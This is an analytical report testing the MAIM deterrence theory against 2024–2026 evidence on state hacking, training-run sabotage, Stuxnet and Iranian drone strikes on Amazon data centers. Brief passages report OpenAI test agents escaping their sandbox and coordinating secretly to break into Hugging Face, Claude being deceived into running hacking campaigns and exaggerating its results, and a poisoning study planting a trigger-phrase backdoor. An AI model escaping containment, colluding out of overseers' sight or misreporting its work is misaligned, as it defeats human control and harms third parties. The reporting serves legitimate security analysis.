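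The remaining problem Arnold raised is that the access a spy needs to judge a rival's progress also lets him steal it. MAIM requires each government to tolerate the other's spying, as the superpowers to some extent did in the Cold War. But a stolen file describing a new training method both shows how far the rival has got and helps the thief catch up. The victim can't tell which purpose the thief had and has every reason to tighten security, which makes the thief's next estimate less accurate. Arnold added that a state might spread false information to make itself look further behind than it was. Most of the doubtful claims on the public record instead make a state look further ahead. ChinaTalk questioned whether Chinese AI chips would perform as their makers promised, and companies that want customers and investors generally exaggerate. This is weak evidence about how a secret military project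 would behave, because it would need neither customers nor investors.

In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely and could push states toward early or mistaken attacks. But they denied that MAIM was to blame, arguing that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers and that MAIM at least comes with proposals to reduce them, such as transparency and verification.

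This argument is persuasive as a defense of their advice. If two governments are going to fear each other's AI projects anyway, it is better for them to see more of those projects. In the 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues likened mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military deployments. Commercial satellites already observe data centers in much the same way, but seeing the work inside would take inspections or something like them.

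The reply is a weaker defense of the claim that MAIM already existed. If poor visibility affects every AI race, it also affected the one under way in early 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* said that MAIM described the superpowers' situation. A government can't be relied on to stop a bid for dominance if it can't tell that bid from the development of a new chatbot.

Deterrence might still work with less information than this. A government planning a secret bid doesn't know what its rival can see, and a cautious leader might hold back just for fear of an informant or a compromised phone, even if neither exists. But someone planning only a large commercial data center, who knows how similar it looks from above, has the same grounds for worry. Restraint gives them little protection unless they can show that the project is harmless.

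## Did state-linked hackers show that rival AI projects could be sabotaged?

After locating a rival's AI project, a government must still gain access to its systems to sabotage it by hacking. Between 2024 and 2026, American and Chinese authorities each accused the other of serious break-ins, and some of the evidence is public. Most of the intruders took information. One Chinese group kept hidden access to American utilities and could later use that access to do damage. Only one set of attacks visibly disrupted an AI developer, and nobody has shown that a state was behind it.

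| Case | What the intruders did | Who attributed it, and on what evidence | Reply of the accused state | Was an AI developer the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, public since autumn 2024 | Stole call records and officials' communications from telephone companies | US and allied agencies, from investigations at the victims | China denied it | No, but a data-center operator was probably affected |
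| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Stole data from a few of about 30 organizations | Anthropic, from activity on its own service | China denied it | Anthropic named no victims |
| Volt Typhoon, US-led advisory of February 2024 | Pre-positioned in power, water, transport and communications networks | US agencies, from their work at compromised utilities | China denied it in public, and reportedly hinted at it in private | No |
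| National Time Service Center, 2022–2024, disclosed October 2025 | Stole staff data and allegedly tried to enter a timing system | China's Ministry of State Security, with a technical report | The US Embassy did not address it | No |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Flooded public services with traffic | Chinese security companies, from internet addresses | No formal accusation to answer | Yes |

### Theft of information

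Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who broke into several major American telephone companies. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that they obtained senior officials' calls and text messages, and compares the campaign to the espionage that the United States conducts against its adversaries. In August 2025, agencies from more than a dozen allied countries blamed three Chinese technology companies for espionage of this kind, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*.

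In June 2025 the news site Nextgov reported that American agencies had listed Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-center operators, among the campaign's likely victims. Digital Realty rents space to other companies, and hackers in its network would not necessarily have access to its tenants' computers. No agency has said publicly how far the hackers got.

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions per target. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have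 found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published few of the technical details that other investigators would need to check this. Its description of the campaign is probably reliable, because a company can see much of what customers do on its service, but the link to the Chinese state is supported only by Anthropic's statement. The skill shown in an attack has also become weaker evidence of who is behind it. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that AI now lets individuals run hacking campaigns on the scale of a state's (Riley 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*).

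GTG-1002 made intrusion cheaper, which helps anyone who wants to spy on or sabotage many companies. But the company whose model the hackers used could monitor them. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who have since reduced outside monitoring by running AI models inside their victims' cloud accounts, at the victims' expense.

### Attempts on developers and chip makers

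There is much less evidence of attempts to hack frontier developers directly. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had sent malicious emails to its employees while posing as a customer who needed help. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. In July 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that three China-aligned groups had targeted Taiwan's chip industry with similar emails.

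The hackers in a campaign that Proofpoint disclosed in the autumn of 2026 targeted AI policy experts, not American AI developers. They posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the experts' logins, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*. In February 2026 the fake Anthropic employee wrote to a think-tank analyst asking for comments on the military use of Claude. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* reports that Proofpoint found no successful break-in and linked the group to Beijing partly because its targets suited Chinese interests. The choice of targets is reasonable but fairly weak evidence of that link. Developers also accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, which needs no break-in. OpenAI accused people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distillation but said those people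 had not compromised a database, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

Employees got further than outside hackers. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, took about 2,000 pages of confidential documents on Google's AI and supercomputing infrastructure, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. A court in San Francisco convicted him in 2026. Such documents would help a competitor copy Google's systems and would also help a saboteur understand them.

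Another case raised suspicion of Saudi involvement. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's staff found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors later said that the Saudi engineer they had charged had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop and had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that his lawyers say there is no evidence he acted for Saudi intelligence. OpenAI saw no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

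In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers depend on, after admitting to an affair with a business associate whom American officials suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the allegation a smear, and Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's MI6, said in the Mint article that nobody had offered solid evidence either way. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later after the US government advised that his return posed no risk to national security, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*. In December a criminal gang claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's files, including plans for data centers. Nvidia had not confirmed the theft, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*, and no public evidence connects the gang to a state.

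As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of state-linked hackers reaching the systems a frontier developer uses to train its models. Such a case could easily stay secret, because a developer might not notice the intruders, or might notice them and prefer not to tell its customers.

Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA* relays an account that anonymous officials from several countries gave the New York Times. They said the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, had spent at least two years collecting intelligence on the chip industry and helping Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, partly by smuggling. They were describing an effort to catch up, and an agency with that assignment has a reason not to sabotage the companies it steals from, because an investigation into the damage might end its access.

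### Hidden access to power, water and time

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, is better evidence of planned disruption than anything aimed at AI companies. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several allies reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In some networks, it had kept access for at least five years.

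The agencies based their conclusion on investigations inside the compromised organizations. The targets were of little use to ordinary spies. After stealing passwords the hackers did very little, and security companies that watched them saw no theft of other data. But the hackers came back for new passwords. At one organization they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. They also tested their access to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could move to another.

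CISA and its partners said such access could let the hackers, among other things, interfere with energy and water controls or with the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of server rooms. Hendrycks and colleagues described overt cyberattacks on similar targets, cooling systems and power plants. A group that can turn off the cooling in a utility's server room has some of the skills it would need to do the same at an AI data center, though a large training site has far more elaborate cooling and usually much better security than a small water company.

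At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure to U.S. support for Taiwan, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. In public, Chinese officials had blamed a criminal group or accused the Americans of inventing Volt Typhoon. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* calls the Geneva signal the first of its kind. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. American officials later concluded that Beijing wanted to scare the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

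If the Americans understood correctly, this was an attempt to deter them by privately threatening cyber sabotage, which is rather like what MAIM predicts, but it concerned Taiwan. The dates also count against an AI motive. Access that was at least five years old in February 2024 began by early 2019, before ChatGPT existed and when hardly any official was thinking about superintelligence. A government could still use old access for a new purpose. SecurityWeek mentions that the hackers spent 300 days in the US electric grid in 2023. The network they were in belonged to a small utility in Massachusetts. No agency has said that any of the compromised utilities supplied a frontier data center.

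A power cut would also do less harm to an AI project than to a hospital. Large data centers have backup generators, and some AI sites generate much of their own electricity. If the power failed anyway, the training run would stop and could resume later from a saved copy. To delay a project by months, the attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or cut the power repeatedly.

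China made a comparable accusation in October 2025. The Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time. Power grids, banks and communications networks need precise time to synchronize their equipment. According to the Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the ministry said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools and claimed to have evidence, but its statement did not provide that evidence. In response, the US Embassy called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

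China's national cyber emergency center published a technical account, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. According to this account, the NSA began monitoring the phones of more than ten employees of China's National Time Service Center in March 2022, through a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. From April 2023, it used logins stolen from the phones to enter the time center's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it moved through several internal systems and tried to attack a high-precision timing system that navigation depends on.

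Outsiders can't easily check this account. The Record notes that Western commentators see such announcements as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking. The operation is plausible, though, since the NSA's job includes spying on institutes that serve the Chinese military. But spying alone would not show that the NSA was preparing sabotage. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), a Chinese state media report, lists power cuts, paralyzed transport and failed space launches among the possible results of an attack on the center, but the ministry did not claim that any of them had happened. The ministry inferred the motive from the target, much as US agencies did with Volt Typhoon, but CISA and its partners could also cite years of odd behavior by the hackers.

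### The attacks on DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, while its app topped the American download charts, DeepSeek restricted new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. In this case, it is certain that the target was a frontier developer and that somebody caused disruption.

Chinese security companies that studied the traffic described floods of requests meant to overwhelm DeepSeek's servers and attempts to guess passwords. One of them, QiAnXin, said the password-guessing came from internet addresses in the United States, and Chinese state media spread the finding widely. QiAnXin also saw two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, join the attack at the end of the month. Botnet operators commonly rent out their networks to anyone who pays.

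An American IP address shows only where a device was, and the person controlling it may be in another country. Many attacks come through the United States because it has a huge number of poorly secured devices and rented servers. Rivals, criminals, people who had bet on Nvidia's shares or bored teenagers could all have had a reason to attack a company getting so much attention that week. A sudden surge of real users may also have caused some of the trouble. No government is known to have made a formal accusation backed by evidence.

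The attacks also fell short of the sabotage MAIM describes, which would disrupt a rival's AI development. They made it harder to open an account, but nobody has reported that they touched DeepSeek's training systems, which a developer normally keeps apart from its public website. Two days later the security company Wiz announced a more worrying discovery. DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password, so a foreign intelligence service could have got into it without a botnet. The database held over a million lines of records, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

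### Would one flaw in Slack or an iPhone be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a "Slack or iPhone zero-day", a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

This claim is believable as it applies to office conversations. If the Chinese account of the Time Service Center is true, the NSA used a single flaw in a phone's messaging service to get employees' contacts, messages, photographs and locations, and then the logins to their work computers. A single flaw can also expose many organizations at once. In July 2025 Chinese state-linked groups were among those who exploited unrepaired flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and investigators soon counted about 400 victims, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

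The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but a spy agency could presumably have done the same. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so he could learn about the technology but not tamper with it.

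Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI later used Claude to get into OpenAI and reached some of its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were doing security testing, and no state was involved.

A larger failure took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into the site between July 11 and 13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that they had been coordinating on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI developers, did not work out until July 20, about a week later, that its own agents were probably responsible. No state ordered the attack, but it showed that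 a determined intruder could break into a site on which much of the industry relies, and a state could probably have done so too.

The claim about Slack and iPhones therefore holds up reasonably well for espionage, though no public case shows a state using such a flaw against a frontier developer. But the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict which employees could discuss sensitive projects and to keep some technology on offline computers. With those restrictions, a spy who read one team's Slack messages might learn little about another team's work.

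### Why spying on a training run is easier than spoiling it

Degrading a training run without anyone noticing takes much more than reading messages. An intruder has to reach the computers that control the run, get permission to change something on them, and understand the developer's own software well enough to know which change will make the model worse. The effect also has to be large enough to matter but small enough that engineers don't investigate.

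Training runs on thousands of chips fail constantly, and developers plan for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days in the training of Meta's largest model on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, nearly eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. Automatic systems handled almost all of these failures, and the chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful work. The software regularly saved the state of the model, so each restart lost only the work done since the last save. An attacker who only caused more crashes would be adding to a problem that the developer had built its systems to handle.

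Hendrycks and colleagues list the software that handles faulty chips as a possible target. If an attacker disabled it, ordinary chip failures would become much more disruptive. But the engineers would see at once that the training run kept stopping, and they would certainly look for the cause, even if they might not suspect a foreign government.

Subtle corruption of the training itself is harder to catch. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training is unpredictable enough to give "cover to many cyberattacks", and some published experience supports this. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the loss (the measure of the model's errors) jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and skipped some of the data. The jumps did not recur when they later fed the same data to the model from a different starting point, so bad data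 alone had not caused them. The engineers continued training without a full explanation, and a saboteur's interference could be mistaken for the same kind of unexplained jump.

Other evidence suggests that sabotage would be hard to hide. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer who can do this would have reason to investigate a model that does much worse than predicted. DeepSeek said that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model while training V3. As training becomes more regular, tampering becomes harder to pass off as an accident. But loss is an average, so a model can reach the predicted loss and still be worse than expected at a particular skill, such as programming. Developers can't yet predict those skills as well as they can predict loss.

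The best public example of sabotaged training involved an intern, not hackers or a state. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed the intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a research team's training. Chinese media claimed that he had affected more than 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected, but it sued him for about $1.1 million. The case shows that someone with the right access can spoil training at a leading company, and press reports suggested that his colleagues had spent weeks looking for the fault. However, an outsider would first have to get the account access and knowledge of the team's work that the intern already had.

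Attackers could also tamper with a model without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their training data from the open internet. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed with the size of the model, up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. An attacker could plant a hidden fault this way with little effort, but it would not slow an intelligence recursion, because it would not make the model worse at research in general.

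Backups help less against hidden corruption than against crashes, because copies made after the corruption began also contain the damage, and the developer has to find the last clean one. The victim loses roughly the time since the corruption began plus the time it takes to find the cause. If hackers had ruined DeepSeek's V3 run from the first day and DeepSeek had noticed only at the end, it would have lost just under two months plus the time the investigation took. Delaney's forecast relies on a delay of at least six months. To cause that delay through covert tampering alone, an attacker would probably have to spoil one run after another while the engineers searched for him, or target a project whose runs took much longer.

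### The precedent of Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for covert sabotage, struck Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium and fed the control room recordings of normal operation. The worm reached the plant's control system even though the system had no direct connection to the internet. For some time the engineers seem to have blamed faulty parts. Stuxnet showed that a state can get into a closely guarded site and do physical damage that looks accidental.

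Stuxnet's measured effect was more modest. In December 2010, David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them. In the RUSI Journal in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's production of enriched uranium had risen during the attacks, and argued that the worm may have helped Iran by making its engineers more careful. Others believe that production would have risen faster without the worm, and estimate that it delayed Iran by anywhere from a few months to about two years.

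AI is a harder target in some ways. Developers can restore a damaged model from a backup copy, which isn't possible with a broken centrifuge. Natanz used the same industrial controllers for years, and the attackers reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's before they used it. AI developers constantly rewrite their training software, so an attack built for one version might not work a few months later. The Natanz attackers also knew more about their results, because international inspectors visited regularly and counted the machines, which is where the estimate of 1,000 comes from. No inspectors visit frontier data centers, so a government that tampered with a rival's training run might never learn whether it had worked.

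Chips and software are more uniform across AI companies than centrifuges were across nuclear programs, which makes sabotage easier. Developers also give thousands of employees and AI agents access to systems that change daily, and Natanz was never that open. But AI can also help defenders, and OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the recorder in its conference room had come from.

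Stuxnet also delayed Iran in ways that the count of broken machines leaves out. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the Iranians, unable to explain the failures, had shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to search for sabotage and had dismissed some of their staff. An AI developer that suspected tampering might also stop a training run, go through months of code and data, and lock out engineers it needed. That could delay a project for longer than the tampering itself, but a covert saboteur tries to avoid raising suspicion.

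## How vulnerable did data centers prove to physical attack?

A physical attack is unmistakably sabotage to the data center's owner, and it can destroy equipment that backup copies can't replace. When Hendrycks and colleagues included kinetic attack in their escalation ladder in early 2025, they had no real case to learn from, so they reasoned from what the weapons could do. They wrote that nothing can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. A year later, Iran attacked several data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, with drones, which are far slower and cheaper than those missiles.

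### The first strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. AWS has a group of data centers, called a region, in each of those two countries. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), every AWS region has at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep running.

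The first hit came at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. In a notice quoted in 404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai*, Amazon said "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE and caused sparks and fire. Firefighters then shut off power to the building and its generators. Customers reported trouble in another UAE zone the same day.

In Bahrain the fault began at 8:56 a.m. on March 2, according to the time stamps on Amazon's notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Some reports date all the damage to March 1, perhaps because it was still that evening in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on March 1 and the damage in Bahrain on the same morning. Amazon's times contradict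 both claims. Someone may have mistaken 4:30 a.m. Pacific time for UAE time, which is twelve hours ahead in winter.

Drones struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another drone hit something close to a facility in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The company had at first described a "localized power issue" in Bahrain that it expected to take many hours to fix. It blamed drones only after more than 18 hours, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that this was its first confirmation of direct hits. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles had struck all three facilities, but Amazon is the better source on its own buildings. Amazon did not name the type of drone, but RUSI's analysts identify the ones in the UAE as Shaheds, the propeller-driven Iranian drones that Russia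 has fired at Ukraine by the thousand. Most estimates put the price of one in the tens of thousands of dollars.

Besides the damage from the explosions, Amazon reported interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from the firefighting. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired, and some services in the third were affected because they depended on them. Rented servers, file storage and databases became unreliable in both countries. Kahn reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Earlier software failures at AWS had spread around the world, but AP found that this disruption stayed local and limited.

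### Eight months without recovery

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March. On April 1, an Iranian attack set fire to a company's facility there. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* reported that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed the fire without naming the company, and that a source told the Financial Times the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. The Tech Portal's *AWS cloud operations in Bahrain reportedly disrupted after Iran-linked strike* (2026) linked the fire to a site in Hamala owned by the telephone company Batelco. Amazon declined to comment at the time but later acknowledged losing a second Bahrain zone in April, without giving the day or address.

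That second loss took the whole Bahrain region offline. In an internal memo reported by Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain* (2026), Amazon described both Gulf regions as "hard down" and told its teams to keep only the services that customers needed in order to leave. On April 30 it warned that recovery would take several months. MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their systems in Bahrain could no longer be moved or backed up. Pingoru's page marks the Bahrain incident as "resolved" on April 21, after 50 days, but the region had plainly not recovered by then.

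In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's later account of how it lost its Bahrain region mentions only events in March and April. Either the claim was false or the missiles hit a site already out of use.

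Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon gave up on recovering part of the data on September 15, 198 days after the first strike. On November 18, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies Amazon's notices, still listed both regions as having a major outage.

| Zone | What hit it | Condition, by Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, az2 | Direct drone strike on March 1 | Amazon can't recover data stored only there |
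| UAE, az3 | Probably the other direct strike | Recovery still under way in September |
| UAE, az1 | No strike that Amazon reported | Normal in early March, but "affected" by September |
| Bahrain, az2 | Drone strike nearby, March 2 local time | Amazon can't recover data stored only in Bahrain |
| Bahrain, unnamed zone | Disruption in April, probably from the April 1 strike | Its loss made the whole region unavailable |

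The zones worked as designed against a single strike. The Bahrain region kept running for a month after losing one zone, and Amazon says most customers used that month to move out. The design failed when Iran struck again. Spacing buildings a few dozen kilometers apart is a good precaution against fires and floods, but it does little against an enemy that can choose targets anywhere in the country. Greater distances did help, since most customers in both countries were able to restart in other AWS regions.

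### Why Iran attacked, and whom it threatened

The IRGC claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site had been deliberately targeted to find out what such centers did for the enemy's forces. The US military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that it ran Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. But RUSI's analysts think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether any military work ran in these particular buildings. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and warn companies that work for the Pentagon, and that it also valued the disruption to daily life.

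The Gulf attacks had nothing to do with who builds superintelligence first. MAIM's escalation ladder also places attacks on data centers before broader hostilities, whereas in the Gulf the war came first. A government already under bombardment has much less to lose by hitting a data center. The attacks are therefore good evidence of what drones can do to such buildings, but almost no evidence of whether China or the United States would order a peacetime strike to stop a training run.

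Iran's threats were more relevant to frontier AI than its strikes. After the March strikes, the Tasnim news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The day before the April 1 strike, the IRGC again threatened American technology companies in the Middle East. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple as targets of that threat, and other reports add Meta and Tesla.

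Later in April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center under construction in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. The video showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that it lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran had therefore learned the location of one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. But the threat was part of its retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, and Iran did not demand that OpenAI stop developing anything.

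### From a cloud region to a training campus

A frontier training campus shares the weakness that made Amazon's buildings easy to disable. The chips sit behind walls, but the cooling units, generators and gas turbines mostly stand outside. A drone with a small warhead can knock out chillers, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that an attacker who disabled some of them could take a site fully offline.

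AI training is harder to move to another data center than ordinary cloud work. A bank can run its payment system on a few servers in Frankfurt if a data center in Bahrain is damaged, but a developer in the middle of a training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections among them, and other customers are usually using those. Justin Copie, the chief executive of an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Copie sells cloud services, so he has an interest in saying this, but AI developers have constantly complained of chip shortages too.

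However, an AI developer has less data at risk than Amazon's customers had. A saved copy of a trillion-parameter model, including what the software needs to resume training, takes up roughly 15 terabytes, which a developer can send to another continent within hours. A developer that does this regularly would lose time and equipment in an attack, but not the model.

The slow recovery in the Gulf also may not show how long repairs would take elsewhere. Amazon's crews worked in a war zone where local authorities controlled access, and the company had little reason to install expensive new equipment where Iran might strike again. After a single strike in peacetime, a well-funded American developer could start rebuilding at once, though it would have to wait alongside other buyers for chips, transformers and cooling equipment.

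### Protection in the United States and China

AP describes the usual security at AWS sites as guards, fences, cameras and alarms, all of which keep out people on foot. The main protection American data centers have against air attack is the width of the Pacific. A drone from Iran has to fly at most a few hundred kilometers to reach Dubai or Bahrain, while a Shahed launched from China would run out of fuel about a fifth of the way to Texas.

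Data centers far from any front line could still be attacked with small drones. In June 2025 Ukraine drove trucks full of them into Russia and launched them at air bases, including one more than 4,000 kilometers from the front. A foreign service could try the same thing near the data centers in Memphis or Abilene. American defenses against small drones have looked unimpressive. Unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, and the military neither stopped them nor established who had sent them. A data center's owner has fewer options than an air base, because federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and a company can't simply shoot one down.

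China has dense air defenses around its capital and coast, and its police watch the movement of people and goods much more closely, so smuggling in drones would be harder. But the United States has bombers, submarines and ships in the western Pacific that can fire conventional cruise missiles at targets well inside China, and one think-tank proposal would have American officials plan for such strikes. China has far fewer conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. The Pentagon gives its DF-27 missile a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach the west coast at best, but not the campuses in Texas and Indiana. An intercontinental missile could reach those campuses, but American commanders watching it approach would have to wonder whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

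This makes physical vulnerability less mutual than the theory requires. The United States could threaten Chinese data centers with conventional weapons, but China would have to rely on saboteurs and smuggled drones or accept a risk of nuclear war that seems out of proportion to delaying a training run.

The two countries also differ in how well their sites fit the paper's advice to build away from cities. China has moved in that direction since 2022 with a national plan to put data centers in its western provinces, including Inner Mongolia, where Huawei's Horinger site is. The plan's stated reasons are cheap power and land. American developers also look for cheap power, which has led them to build in empty parts of Texas but also in Memphis, a city of about 600,000. Neither pattern suggests that anyone chose a site out of fear of attack.

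### Can owners bury or scatter their data centers?

Hendrycks and colleagues considered putting data centers deep underground to protect them from attack. They estimated that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling would be very difficult at that size, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. They concluded that trying to harden massive data centers would be unwise and that governments should reach formal understandings not to do it. They modeled this proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable.

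The figures are plausible and, if anything, favor spreading the computing power across several surface campuses instead. The biggest surface campuses take a little under two years to build, so an underground one would take something like six to ten. By then its design would be several generations of chips out of date. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt has a reported price of $30 billion. At that rate, the $300 billion needed to bury one campus would buy ten separate gigawatt campuses on the surface. Their owner could lose several and still have the rest, whereas an enemy who found the buried campus's entrance or power line could disable all of it.

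The UAE appears to have reached a similar conclusion. Before the war, it planned a single five-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground and a few others, which would hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. The first phase will go ahead largely as planned, with some added protection.

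All this comes from anonymous sources. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. The reported plan supports Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about burying an entire frontier campus, since nobody in the UAE seems to have proposed that. It also shows that a data center can be partly protected without being buried. Concrete, jammers and interceptors won't stop a hypersonic missile, but they should help a good deal against drones, which did the damage in the Gulf.

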